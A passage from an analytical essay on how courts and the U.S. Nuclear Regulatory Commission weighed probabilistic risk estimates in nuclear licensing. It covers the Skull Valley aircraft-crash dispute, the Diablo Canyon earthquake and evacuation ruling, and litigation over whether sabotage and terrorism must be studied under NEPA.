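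On March 10, 2003, the board rejected this reduction and ruled that the risk was more than four times the limit. It was not convinced that a pilot who was trying to restart a failed engine and preparing to eject, and who might not be able to see the ground, would so reliably think of the casks and avoid them. The reduction decided the case, because applying it to the board's own figure would have lowered the risk to about 0.6 in a million, which is under the limit.

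This is perhaps the best evidence that testing the numbers can work. The result depended on how people behave in an emergency, even though the formula looked technical. Former Air Force pilots testified about that behavior for both sides, and a judge without engineering training could follow their testimony. A reviewer who checked only whether the company had explained its method might well have accepted the 85 percent reduction.

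The company then argued that most crashes would not break a cask open. After further hearings in 2004, largely closed to the public for security reasons, the board agreed. It ruled two to one on February 24, 2005, that the chance of a crash that released radiation was below one in a million a year. Since the estimated chance of any crash was 4.3 in a million a year, this meant that fewer than about 23 percent of crashes would breach a cask. Peter Lam, a technical member of the board, dissented. The Commission upheld the decision that September and issued the license in February 2006. The Interior Department refused to approve the lease, however, and the utilities never built the site.

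The board reasonably moved from crashes to releases, because a crash that leaves the casks intact does the public little radiological harm. But the sequence shows how much the outcome depends on a fixed limit. An estimate of 0.9 in a million would pass and one of 1.1 would fail, although nobody can measure such a risk to within 20 percent. An applicant that fails can also refine its analysis until it passes, and an objector may not be able to afford an expert for each new round.

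### Courts in Japan, Germany and Canada

The Osaka District Court examined a statistical assumption in December 2020, when it canceled the approval of two reactors at the Ohi plant. The operator, Kansai Electric, had estimated the largest earthquake the plant might face by measuring the nearby faults and applying a formula fitted to past earthquakes. The formula gives an average, and real earthquakes on faults of the same size are often stronger. If the formula predicts a strength of 100 and earthquakes on similar faults commonly range from 50 to 200, a design based on 100 does not account for the stronger ones.

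The regulator's own review guide called for attention to this variation. The court found that the regulator had never considered whether to add a margin for it, and held that this was a serious flaw in the review. The regulator maintained that its other cautious assumptions, such as those about fault size, were enough. This argument resembles the offset O'Connor accepted in *Baltimore Gas*. The judges applied a test from a 1992 Supreme Court ruling on the Ikata plant, under which courts consider whether the safety standards were unreasonable or the review contained errors too serious to overlook. They did not calculate an earthquake of their own. The government appealed to the Osaka High Court later that month, so the ruling did not become final and the reactors kept their approval in the meantime.

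A German court went further in March 1977, two weeks before McMillan's decision. The administrative court in Freiburg canceled the permit for a reactor at Wyhl because the design had no protection against a bursting reactor vessel. The judges accepted that a burst was very unlikely but thought the consequences grave enough to require protection. A higher court heard extensive expert evidence and reinstated the permit in 1982. The Federal Administrative Court upheld that result in 1985. It ruled that the executive is responsible for assessing such risks and that judges should mainly check whether the authority investigated properly and avoided acting arbitrarily. The first two courts had heard experts on the same vessel and reached opposite conclusions, which makes it hard to argue that a trial reliably finds the right answer.

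In Canada, the dispute was over proposed new reactors at Darlington, Ontario. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Case Chart* (2024), the Federal Court ruled in 2014 that the environmental assessment was deficient on hazardous emissions, spent fuel and severe common-cause accidents, and sent those subjects back to the review panel. A common-cause accident could damage several reactors on a site together, as at Fukushima. In 2015 the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and reinstated the license to prepare the site, because it thought the lower court had substituted its own view for that of the expert panel that had heard the evidence. In 2016 the same court upheld the environmental assessment for refurbishing Darlington's existing reactors. The agency describes the appeal rulings as consistently deferential to the regulator.

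The Canadian ruling is more defensible than it may seem, because a review panel separate from the applicant had already examined the evidence. The ruling is weakest on the missing study of common-cause accidents, since judges can see that a study is missing without redoing any calculations.

### Judging the analysts instead of the physics

After lawsuits over particle colliders, the law professor Eric Johnson proposed a way around judges' lack of scientific knowledge. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which they feared might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. The federal district court dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September because the American share was too small for NEPA to apply. An appeals court affirmed in 2010, holding that Wagner's fear was too speculative to give him standing. Neither court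 had to decide whether the physicists' assurances of safety were sound.

Johnson argued in the *Tennessee Law Review* in 2009 that a court should not have to choose between accepting such assurances and trying to settle the physics. Judges regularly assess whether people are careful and impartial. They can ask whether the theory behind a safety assurance has been stable, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, whether the reviewers' careers depend on the project, and whether pressure within a close professional group discouraged doubt.

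The collider assurances had changed. In 1999 physicists reviewing an American collider argued that such machines could not produce black holes. New theories then suggested that they might, and a 2003 safety report relied instead on the prediction that any black hole would evaporate at once. In 2008 physicists added that cosmic rays had long been striking very dense stars without destroying them. Without understanding the equations, a judge can notice that experts gave a confident assurance and later had to replace the reason for it. But scientists should improve their arguments, and the 2008 argument was stronger because it did not depend on evaporation.

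McMillan's treatment of WASH-1400 largely fits Johnson's approach. He doubted the study because of who wrote it and how it read, and a year later the Lewis group, which had the expertise he lacked, showed that his suspicion was justified. But he could not have determined from those signs whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and the Lewis group could not determine this either.

Incentives are also a poor way to choose between two experts when both have them. Kendall was a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against lax reactor regulation, and Orange County had hired Thompson to make its case. A judge who discounts everyone with a stake may have no witnesses left. Johnson's questions are more useful for deciding how much to trust an official estimate when nobody has produced a credible alternative, as often happens with a new technology.

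### What judges get wrong and what hearings cost

McMillan's own opinion is good evidence for Bazelon's worry about judges and science. He wrote that control rods have "some type of insulating or shielding function", but they absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. He also described the heat from radioactive decay as a constant 7 percent of the reactor's output. The heat starts near that level at shutdown but drops below 2 percent within about an hour. Neither error affected his decision, because he refused to choose between the estimates, but a judge deciding whether an emergency pump could keep up with the heat would need to know how quickly the heat falls.

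The Federal Rules of Evidence let a court appoint its own expert, and licensing boards have technical members. This expertise reduces the risk of elementary mistakes, but it does not ensure agreement, as Lam's dissent showed.

The expense of hearings is harder to avoid. The Charlotte hearing took only four days, partly because McMillan did not try to settle the figures. The Private Fuel Storage license took more than eight years from application to approval, and the question of aircraft crashes alone needed two rounds of hearings. Utah could pay for experts over that time, but most neighbors of a plant cannot, and Congress has barred the NRC from paying objectors' expenses. Full hearings may therefore test an estimate thoroughly only when the opponent is a state or a county.

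A full hearing is most worthwhile when the rival estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold that decides the case. In Charlotte they did not, because McMillan considered the danger real enough on either side's odds. In Skull Valley the company's estimate was below the limit and Utah's was above it, and the hearing exposed the assumption that made the difference. NEPA sets no numerical limit, but if the board in *Orange County* had used one in a million, the staff's estimate would have been a fifth of the limit and the county's 16 times the limit. On this reasoning, the county had a good claim to cross-examine the staff's experts about whether workers could reach the pools. The NRC's new one-year target for most contested hearings could leave time for a short hearing on a single question like that, but probably not for two rounds like those over Skull Valley.

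## Which probability counts: the Diablo Canyon earthquake ruling

The two sides in a licensing dispute may accept the same accident estimates and still disagree about which probability the NRC should calculate from them. This happened in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986), a D.C. Circuit case about whether the emergency plan for California's Diablo Canyon plant had to allow for an earthquake. The full court split five to four. Judge Robert Bork, for the majority, put the chance of an earthquake and an unrelated reactor accident in the same week at about 1 in 36 million. Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting, thought the NRC should ask how likely an earthquake was once an accident had happened, a chance 2,500 times larger on Bork's figures.

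### A fault three miles away

The AEC gave Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) permits to build the two reactors in 1968 and 1970, when the nearest known significant fault was 18 to 20 miles away. Offshore oil exploration then revealed the Hosgri Fault within three miles of the site. Local opponents asked the AEC to stop construction, but it let the work continue. In 1981 the NRC's Appeal Board approved a design meant to withstand a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, the strongest it ever expected there. Engineers soon found errors in the design work, and the Commission suspended the license while they spent more than two million hours reanalyzing and modifying the plant.

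The 1986 case concerned the emergency plan instead of the design. The NRC had required little emergency planning before Three Mile Island. Under a rule it adopted in 1980, it may license a reactor only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the authorities can and will take adequate protective measures, such as sheltering or evacuating people, in a radiological emergency. The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency also wrote guidance that called on planners to allow for local obstacles, such as seasonally impassable roads.

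Late in 1980 the NRC's staff asked PG&E to study how an earthquake might complicate the response to an accident, and PG&E hired a consultant to write a report. A year later, in a case about the San Onofre plant, the Commission ruled that the 1980 rule did not require planning for earthquakes that cause an accident or happen during one. The Diablo Canyon licensing board then excluded all evidence on the subject. When PG&E tried to submit the consultant's report, the board refused it, but later admitted the part on evacuation times with every reference to earthquakes blacked out. The board also excluded revisions about earthquakes that the county had made to its own plan.

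The Commission reconsidered in 1984 and kept its position. It reasoned that the plant could withstand any earthquake likely to strike it, so an earthquake was very unlikely to cause a release. It also reasoned that an earthquake strong enough to disrupt the response to some other accident would be too infrequent to need specific planning. It added that a plan that could handle fog and storms would have some flexibility to handle earthquakes too.

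### Bork's arithmetic

Bork had to decide whether this was a rational reading of the rule. He started with the "operating basis earthquake", the strongest that engineers could reasonably expect at the site during the plant's life. The Appeal Board had found that it would happen at most once in 275 years on average. For the accident, he used the NRC's representative estimate for a core melt serious enough to require sheltering or evacuation, 1 in 100,000 a year. Treating the two events as independent, he multiplied them:

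1/275 × 1/100,000 = 1/27,500,000 a year.

Over a 40-year operating life, the chance that both would happen in the same year is

40 × 1/27,500,000 = 1/687,500,

and the chance that both would happen in the same week is

1/687,500 × 1/52 = 1/35,750,000.

Bork called a possibility this small "for any practical purpose, non-existent". He compared it to the chance of a meteorite hitting the plant, which the opponents agreed the NRC could ignore, but he gave no figure for that chance. He warned that requiring the NRC to hold hearings on such dangers would lead to "licensing proceedings that never end and plants that never generate electricity".

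The multiplication is correct for one reactor over 40 years. Diablo Canyon has two reactors, and the NRC has since renewed their licenses until 2044 and 2045, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Diablo Canyon licence extended*. Each reactor's licensed life is now about 60 years. Accounting for both reactors and the longer licenses would triple the probability, but only to about 1 in 12 million.

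### Planning for an accident that has already happened

Bork calculated a joint probability, the chance that two events both happen. Wald wanted the conditional probability, the chance of an earthquake given that an accident has happened. The two are related by a simple formula:

P(accident and earthquake) = P(accident) × P(earthquake, given an accident).

At 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of an accident over 40 years is 1 in 2,500. If earthquakes are independent of accidents, the chance of a 275-year earthquake in any given week is

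1/275 × 1/52 = 1/14,300.

Multiplying 1/2,500 by 1/14,300 gives Bork's figure of 1 in 35.75 million. Wald objected to the first factor. The NRC had adopted its rule because Three Mile Island showed that good design might not prevent every accident, and an emergency plan is useful only after an accident has begun. Similarly, someone choosing lifeboats needs to know how rough the sea is likely to be if the ship sinks, and has no reason to reject boats suited to rough water just because ships rarely sink.

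The same multiplication makes even routine obstacles to evacuation look improbable. Dense fog occurs at Diablo Canyon about 88 days a year, and heavy rain fell on as many as 25 days in one year. The NRC had considered both, and an evacuation study in the record also examined a flood expected once in 100 years.

| Obstacle to evacuation | Chance of it, given an accident | Chance of both in 40 years |
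|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, same day | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Heavy rain, same day | 1 in 15 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 100-year flood, same week | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 13 million |
| 275-year earthquake, same week | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 36 million |

An evacuation plan for a place that has fog one day in four would account for fog. Commissioner Asselstine, dissenting from the 1984 decision, wrote that the probability arguments were "really arguments that we do not need any emergency planning".

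Wald was right about which probability should determine what goes into a plan. The joint probability still affects how much the plan is worth, since money spent preparing for an evacuation is wasted if no accident happens. But that is also true of preparations for fog, and the NRC had already decided that an accident was likely enough to plan for. If it later changed its mind, it could have changed the rule.

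### Bork's comparison with fog and rain

Bork also compared how often the obstacles occur, without multiplying by the chance of an accident. Fog on 88 days a year is 24,200 times as frequent as an earthquake once in 275 years, and rain on 25 days a year is 6,875 times as frequent. He thought differences that large gave the NRC a rational basis for treating earthquakes separately.

This is a good answer to the opponents' claim that the NRC could not rationally consider fog and rain but exclude earthquakes. It also avoids Wald's main objection, because the chance of an accident is the same in each case and so doesn't affect the comparison. Bork didn't need the figure of 1 in 36 million to make this argument.

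However, the comparison does not show where the NRC should draw the line. Wald asked why a once-in-100-years flood was frequent enough to study when a once-in-275-years earthquake was not. Licensing boards elsewhere had considered very severe winter storms, and the plan for the Trojan plant in Oregon allowed for an eruption of Mount St. Helens. Bork answered that the eruption was a special case because the volcano had erupted in 1980 and scientists expected more activity. He also said that the storms were not nearly as rare as the coincidence he had calculated. But his answer about the storms compares the chance of a storm alone with the chance of an earthquake and an accident together, which is the mistake Wald had identified.

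He was more convincing when he said that the NRC had to draw a line somewhere. Wald agreed, but wanted the agency to define "frequently occurring" and apply the definition consistently. The NRC's staff had already suggested a workable test for bad weather, based on whether the conditions "might reasonably be expected to occur during the plant lifetime" and were severe enough to affect evacuation times. An operating basis earthquake meets the first half of that test almost by definition. If such an earthquake occurs on average once in 275 years, the chance of at least one in 40 years is about 14 percent.

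The board had excluded the evidence needed to apply the second half. Bork relied on the operating basis earthquake because the record gave its frequency, but the record had no evidence on how strong an earthquake would have to be to block roads or cut telephone lines. If a weaker one could, 275 years was the wrong figure. Bork replied that earthquakes of any size were rare. A federal history of earthquakes, which was not in the record, listed four around San Luis Obispo in about 200 years, and even at that rate the chance of a coincidence in the same week was only 1 in 6.5 million. Wald pointed to a forecast in the record of about 45 earthquakes of magnitude 5 and six of magnitude 6 in the area over 50 years. That forecast probably covered a wide region. According to the NRC's *Pacific Gas & Electric Company; Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), researchers have documented only two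 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 close to the plant, in 1913 and 1916. The licensing board could have resolved this by hearing evidence on what each size of earthquake would do to local roads.

Counting events also leaves out how long their effects last. Fog lifts within hours or days, but a collapsed bridge may close a road for months. Bork suggested that the earthquake and the accident would probably have to happen less than a week apart, perhaps within 48 hours, which would make the coincidence even less likely. That window is too short if the earthquake comes first. If it closed roads for two months, the chance of an unrelated accident during the closure would be about 1 in 1,700, more than eight times the chance during a single week.

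The majority was also more willing to supply the agency's reasoning than the judges in *Limerick* were three years later. Wald noted that the Commission had called earthquakes infrequent but had never multiplied the probabilities. The staff and PG&E had made that argument, and she thought the court was defending the decision on grounds the Commission had not given. Becker refused to do this in *Limerick* when the NRC's lawyers called severe accidents remote and speculative. Bork answered that the opponents had the burden of proof and that a court should review the whole record. That is generally reasonable, but it was hard on opponents whose evidence the board had refused to hear.

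### When the earthquake causes the accident

If earthquakes and accidents are independent, the practical case for earthquake planning is fairly weak even on Wald's approach, since 1 in 14,300 is a small chance. The case is much stronger if an earthquake can cause an accident, because the average chance of an earthquake then underestimates the chance of one during an accident. An earthquake that damages a reactor's pipes and power supply may also bring down the bridges people need to escape. This is common-cause failure, extended beyond the plant to the roads and telephone lines around it.

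Bork excluded this possibility before he multiplied the probabilities. The NRC had found that the plant could survive an earthquake up to magnitude 7.5 and that a stronger one was extremely unlikely. The opponents had not challenged the finding about the design on appeal. In 1984 all three judges on the panel, including Wald, had accepted that the likelihood of an earthquake triggering an accident was "so small as to be rated zero". The decision therefore rested on an uncontested finding, as *Baltimore Gas* had. Wald now argued that the finding was adequate for judging the design but not for planning for its failure. She still agreed that the NRC could ignore earthquakes above magnitude 7.5, which were very rare and might do so much damage that a plan would help little.

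Both judges should have compared the rarity of a severe earthquake with the rarity of the accident. In the licensing record, the estimated frequency of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake was about once in 100,000 years, which is as likely as the accident for which the NRC required a plan. The Commission had also noted that estimates for the strongest earthquake in a plant's design were typically higher, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. If such an earthquake happens once in 10,000 years and has a 1 percent chance of causing a release, earthquakes would cause one release in a million years. If other causes produce ten releases in the same time, 1 release in 11 would begin with an earthquake. That is 1,300 times the chance of a coincidence in the same week.

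The coincidence Bork calculated would be more likely than an earthquake-caused release only if such releases happened less often than about once in 1.4 billion years. No engineering review could justify that much confidence in a design, particularly one that had needed two million hours of rechecking.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima showed how one event can both cause a reactor accident and hinder the evacuation. A magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power, and then a tsunami flooded the backup generators. Three reactor cores melted while officials tried to evacuate an area where the same disaster had damaged roads and disrupted power and communications. Fukushima is strong evidence against treating the accident and the damage outside the plant as unrelated when estimating the chance of a blocked evacuation. It is not good evidence of how likely this combination is at Diablo Canyon, which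 has different faults and stands on higher ground.

### What later studies of the plant found

In 2008 scientists identified another fault, the Shoreline, less than a mile from the plant. In 2013 an NRC inspector who had worked at Diablo Canyon filed a formal internal dissent, *Diablo Canyon Seismic DPO*. He argued that new information about the Shoreline and two other nearby faults put the plant outside the limits of its approved design. He said it should shut down until PG&E proved its safety equipment could withstand the stronger shaking. The NRC rejected the dissent the next year.

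PG&E's risk assessments better answer the question in the 1986 case, because they break down the estimated accidents by cause. The *Diablo Canyon Power Plant License Renewal Application* includes an older model in which earthquakes account for 46 percent of the first reactor's core damage frequency. In a newer interim model, which includes the Shoreline fault, their share falls to 17 percent, partly because the estimated risk from fire is much higher.

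For an evacuation, the frequency of large early releases matters more. In these, a great deal of radioactive material escapes before people have had much time to leave. In the newer model, the chance of such a release from all causes is about 1 in 83,000 a year, close to Bork's figure of 1 in 100,000 for a serious accident. But earthquakes cause 46 percent of these releases in the model, whereas Bork had assumed they caused almost none. The chance that an earthquake caused a given large early release is therefore about 6,600 times the chance of an unrelated earthquake in the same week.

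The estimate for earthquakes could easily be wrong by a large factor, and the NRC's 1984 reference document allowed for an error of up to 30 times in either direction. Even if PG&E overstated the risk by that much, earthquakes would still cause about 1 in 36 large early releases. The conclusion that an evacuation plan should allow for earthquakes therefore does not depend on a precise estimate.

PG&E completed a new seismic assessment in 2018, after the NRC told operators to restudy their hazards in light of Fukushima. The NRC staff's review, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (2019), reported that earthquakes would cause core damage about once in 36,000 reactor-years and a large early release about once in 190,000. Over 40 years, one reactor would have about a 1 in 4,800 chance of such a release. The two rates were about three and five times the values at which the staff had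 to look more closely for improvements, but the staff found none that would reduce the risk enough to justify the cost. The largest contributor to early releases was failure of the containment's outer shell, which would be very expensive to strengthen.

That review supports part of the NRC's original argument. The leading sequences for a large early release involved shaking of more than three times the force of gravity, and PG&E's analysts assumed that plant operators would fail at every task in such conditions. An evacuation plan might not achieve much in those conditions either. Wald gave essentially this reason for leaving out the strongest earthquakes. It concerns whether planning would work, which is a separate issue from whether earthquakes are too unlikely to cause an accident.

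### A meltdown every 715 years

The plant's opponents think even the 2018 estimate is far too low. In March 2024 Mothers for Peace and two other groups asked the NRC to close the plant immediately. Their expert, the geophysicist Peter Bird, estimated that earthquakes would cause core damage once every 715 years, a frequency 47 times PG&E's estimate. In *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird*, Bird (2024) wrote that the company's newer assessments had "fatal flaws".

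Bird argued that the hills beside the plant are rising because one block of rock is sliding over another along gently sloping thrust faults, at 2.0 to 2.8 millimeters a year. He used the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024 as a model. The fault there slipped by an average of two meters, and it takes about 715 years to build up that much movement at 2.8 millimeters a year:

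2,000 mm ÷ 2.8 mm a year = about 715 years.

At 2.0 millimeters a year, the interval would be 1,000 years. Instruments near the Noto earthquake recorded shaking at 1 to 2.3 times the force of gravity, and Bird assumed that similar shaking at Diablo Canyon would damage the core every time.

The NRC rejected the estimate in June 2025. It said surveys should have found an active thrust fault 70 to 100 kilometers long if one existed, and that ancient shorelines indicate the hills have risen only 0.1 to 0.2 millimeters a year. Bird had also inferred from unusually weak gravity that the hills have a deep root of thickened crust, but published research attributed the weak gravity to low-density rock near the surface. PG&E's study had included several models of the local faults, one with some of Bird's ideas, and allowed for undiscovered faults. Bird replied that his total did not depend on one undiscovered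 fault, because several smaller ones could produce the same movement.

The NRC's argument about a single large fault was stronger than Bird's, since several kinds of evidence supported it. Bird's assumption that every such earthquake would cause core damage also needs more support than a comparison with Japan. But his reply about several smaller faults is harder to dismiss, and he never could question PG&E's experts before a licensing board. The NRC handled the request as a petition for enforcement, which its staff decides, and courts generally will not review a refusal to take enforcement action.

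The 47-fold difference between PG&E's and Bird's estimates matters much more to whether the plant should stay open than to emergency planning, because earthquakes are already a leading cause of the worst releases on PG&E's figures. If Bird is right, they would account for nearly all of the core damage risk.

### What each side would have to prove

The NRC could justify leaving earthquakes out of the plan as improbable only by showing that they cause a negligible share of the accidents that require an evacuation. PG&E's estimates make that very difficult. A better defense would be that planning specifically for earthquakes would not change the outcome, either because the existing plan would still work or because no plan could. In 1986 Bork relied on the plan's radios, dedicated telephone lines, helicopters and boats, and thought common sense was enough to show that they would help after an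 earthquake. They probably would, but that does not establish how many people could leave in time.

The opponents would have to show how strong an earthquake must be to close the main roads, how long an evacuation would then take, and what preparation would reduce the harm. The Commission had evidence that dense fog could lengthen an evacuation to about 10 hours. If damaged bridges lengthened it to 30 hours and a radioactive release could begin after eight, many people might be safer sheltering indoors, and the authorities would need to know that before ordering an evacuation. The consultant's report and the county's revised plan covered how earthquakes would affect the emergency response, and the licensing board could have examined both in the hearings it was already holding on the rest of the plan.

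## Risks without a number: sabotage and terrorism

Nobody has a figure for sabotage or terrorism comparable to the earthquake frequency that judges debated in the Diablo Canyon case. Geologists can count past earthquakes along a fault, but attackers choose their target and timing, and may change their plans when they see more guards. Partly for that reason, the NRC has argued since the 1980s that it may leave deliberate attacks out of its environmental studies. The Third Circuit sided with the agency in 1989 and again in 2009, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled against it in 2006.

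### Sabotage at Limerick

In 1989, the Third Circuit required the NRC to consider design changes against severe accidents but, in the same decision, let the agency leave out sabotage. The Limerick PRA did not cover deliberate damage, which the NRC's staff considered "beyond the state of the art" of such assessments. The agency's Appeal Board added that it knew of no principle for predicting a saboteur's behavior the way one predicts the next high tide.

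The difficulty is narrower than the staff's phrase suggests. Analysts lack a sound estimate of how often someone would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. They cannot get one from the failure rates in a PRA, because those rates describe accidents. If two independent backup generators each fail 1 time in 20, both fail by chance 1 time in 400. A saboteur who wants to melt the core will try to disable both, so the 1 in 400 no longer applies. Analysts can still use the fault tree to identify which combinations of damage would melt the core, and the later stages of the analysis to estimate where the radioactive material would go.

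Limerick Ecology Action, the citizens' group, offered evidence from its supporter Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who counted at least 11 acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981. American power reactors ran for roughly 600 reactor-years in that time, which suggests one act in about 55 reactor-years. But the count does not show what share of such acts could damage a core. If the share is 1 in 10, sabotage would damage a core once in 550 reactor-years, and if it is 1 in 10,000, once in 550,000.

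Becker, writing for the majority, held that the group had to propose a way for the NRC to assess the risk meaningfully, and had not done so. He contrasted the case with a 1980 dispute over restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, in which a licensing board agreed to consider the neighbors' psychological stress. The objectors there had good evidence that stress was measurable, and the NRC's staff conceded that others were already measuring some of it. Becker acknowledged that the agency had studied earthquakes at Limerick despite their uncertainty, but did not think the inconsistency made its decision arbitrary. He also cautioned that an agency cannot escape its duty merely by asserting that a risk is unquantifiable.

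Scirica, dissenting on this issue, thought the NRC had done just that. In 1983 the agency itself had proposed that analysts use scenarios and expert judgment where data on sabotage were limited, and state their results in words if they could not give numbers. The staff cited no studies showing that these methods would fail, and some of the agency's outside advisers had been urging it for years to attempt a PRA of sabotage.

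The staff had also said that any added risk from sabotage fell within the uncertainties of its accident estimates. Scirica could not see how the staff knew this. This objection is the best point in his dissent, because nobody can say that a risk fits inside an error range without some idea of its size. The majority answered that the group should have supplied a method, which placed the burden on the party with the least access to security information.

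### Why the court did not require a worst case

The group also relied on the White House council's worst-case rule, which would have suited sabotage because an analyst can describe the effects of a successful attack without knowing how likely one is. Becker held that the rule did not bind the NRC, which had never adopted it. In 1983, the Fifth Circuit had instead treated the worst-case duty as part of NEPA itself, which would have bound the NRC. Two months after *Limerick*, the Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis.

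The usual objection to worst-case analysis is that someone can always imagine a worse case. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality tried to answer this objection by explaining that an agency should cover a range of events, from unlikely catastrophes to more likely but milder ones. The 1986 replacement rule went further by requiring credible evidence. An agency could therefore have a duty to study a terrorist attack without having to study the most destructive attack anyone could imagine.

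### Four reasons for leaving out terrorism

In December 2002, the NRC issued four decisions refusing to study terrorism under NEPA. The leading decision concerned the proposed storage site at Skull Valley, where Utah argued that the attacks of September 11, 2001, showed that the danger was greater than anyone had thought. The NRC gave four reasons for refusing, and soon applied them to Diablo Canyon, where PG&E wanted to store spent fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks.

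Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a local resident asked the Ninth Circuit to review that decision. Writing for a unanimous panel in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Thomas (2006) rejected all four reasons. Three years later, in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Roth (2009) upheld the NRC's refusal to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey.

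| The NRC's reason | What it concerns | Thomas, 2006 | Roth, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack is too far removed from the license | Causation | Rejected | Accepted |
| Nobody can determine the risk | Probability | A study does not need an exact figure | The objector must show that a better analysis is possible |
| NEPA requires no worst-case study | Which outcomes to study | True, but the objectors had not asked for one | Not decided |
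| Security information is sensitive | Secrecy | Limits what the agency publishes, not what it studies | A further reason to keep attacks out of NEPA reviews |

Thomas reasoned that the NRC could examine likely weapons, weak points and releases without estimating the probability of an attack. It already did so in its security work. Since 1977 it had required plants to defend against a "design basis threat", a hypothetical attack in which the agency specifies the attackers' number, training and weapons. Thomas also quoted Scirica's dissenting view that no law lets the NRC ignore a risk because it cannot be quantified.

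Thomas also doubted that the risk was unquantifiable, citing the government's public terrorism alerts and a commercial index of terrorism risk. This argument is much weaker than his main one, which does not depend on it. A national alert level does not measure the chance that attackers will choose a particular row of casks in California.

He answered the secrecy argument with *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), in which the Supreme Court said that the Navy might have to study the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons even if it could not publish the study. Secrecy might justify a limited proceeding at Diablo Canyon, but it did not explain why the NRC refused information that the public wanted to give it.

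PG&E asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Department of Justice's response, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, called the ruling wrong but advised the justices to wait, because no other appeals court had squarely disagreed yet and nobody knew how much study the Ninth Circuit would demand. The Court declined to hear the case in early 2007. The NRC then announced that it would follow the ruling only for facilities within the Ninth Circuit.

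### Whether a license can cause an attack

The causation argument goes back to *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that the NRC did not have to consider the stress that fear of another accident caused people living near Three Mile Island. The Court read NEPA to require a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the effect in question, similar to proximate cause in tort law.

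Thomas thought this test did not apply. The Supreme Court had considered the link between a physical change, the restart of a reactor, and its psychological effects. The Diablo Canyon dispute concerned an earlier link, between the agency's license and the physical change an attack would cause. For that link, he asked only whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative", which made causation a question of probability. He found it hard to believe that the NRC thought attacks too remote to study while it was conducting a "top to bottom" security review because of them.

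The Department of Justice replied that taking precautions against an improbable event does not make an agency the cause of it, just as buying an expensive watch does not cause its theft. The thief alone is at fault, as the analogy implies. But NEPA is meant to make agencies think ahead, and someone deciding whether to wear the watch in a dangerous neighborhood would consider the risk of theft.

Applying the Supreme Court's test, Roth found the causal chain too long because an aircraft attack on Oyster Creek would require both a crime by someone else and a failure by the agencies responsible for preventing it. She relied on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), in which a federal agency did not have to study pollution from Mexican trucks because it had no power to keep them out. In her view, an agency's duty extends roughly as far as its control, and the NRC does not control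 the airspace above reactors.

The NRC does not control aircraft, but it regulates the facilities an aircraft would hit. It can require stronger walls, move casks farther apart or refuse a license, whereas the trucking agency had to admit any truck that met its rules. The NRC also studies earthquakes, which it cannot control. Its licensing board spent years on the chance that an F-16 would accidentally crash at Skull Valley, and treated this as a safety question under the Atomic Energy Act, though the NRC had no authority over those flights. In June 2009, less than three months after Roth's decision, the NRC adopted a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft. The rule does not depend on any estimate of how often such an attack would happen.

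A better argument for the NRC is that a license may add little to the danger. The NRC pointed out that spent fuel would be at Diablo Canyon with or without the new casks. But PG&E expected to run out of storage space in 2006, and the reactors would have had to stop without more, so the license allowed them to keep producing spent fuel. Similarly, Oyster Creek's renewal allowed its reactor to run, and so be attacked while running, for up to 20 more years. Roth thought renewing a license was a less direct cause of an attack than building a new facility. But the difference is one of degree, and the NRC could have estimated how much more spent fuel each license would add.

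### An existing study of accidents

Roth had a separate reason for ruling against New Jersey. In a 1996 generic study for license renewals, the NRC had found the risk of sabotage small and predicted that the resulting damage and releases would be no worse than those from an accident inside the plant. It had also examined ways to reduce the harm from severe accidents at Oyster Creek. New Jersey had not explained why the effects of an aircraft attack would differ, and had not sought a waiver of the generic finding.

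The argument that an attack would do the same harm as an accident already studied is more practical than the causation argument, because repeating the study would waste effort. But it covers only the consequences of an attack. Nobody knows how often an attack would succeed, and the NRC had conceded that it could not accurately quantify the threat of sabotage.

Leaving out the probability of attacks can affect whether a safety improvement appears worth its cost. Suppose an improvement costs $2,000 for each person-rem it avoids in accidents, twice the limit the staff used at Limerick. If attacks with the same consequences succeeded as often as accidents happened, and the improvement worked equally well against both, it would avoid twice the dose. The cost would fall to $1,000 per person-rem, which meets the limit. An agency that cannot estimate the frequency of attacks can still calculate how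 frequent they would have to be to change its decision and judge whether that frequency is credible. Neither court asked the NRC to do this.

### What the NRC found when it looked

In February 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to study an attack on the Diablo Canyon casks. The staff issued a draft in May and a final assessment in August, and described its method further in the proceeding that led to the Commission's *In the Matter of Pacific Gas and Electric Co* (2008).

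The staff used intelligence and law enforcement information to choose "plausible" attacks, which included a ground assault and a crash by a large aircraft like those of September 11. It assumed that the attackers would try and succeed, without estimating how likely each attack was, and calculated the dose to the nearest resident, about 1.5 miles away. To do this, it used a computer model to simulate how the escaping material would move downwind, then added the dose from breathing it in to the dose from four days on contaminated ground.

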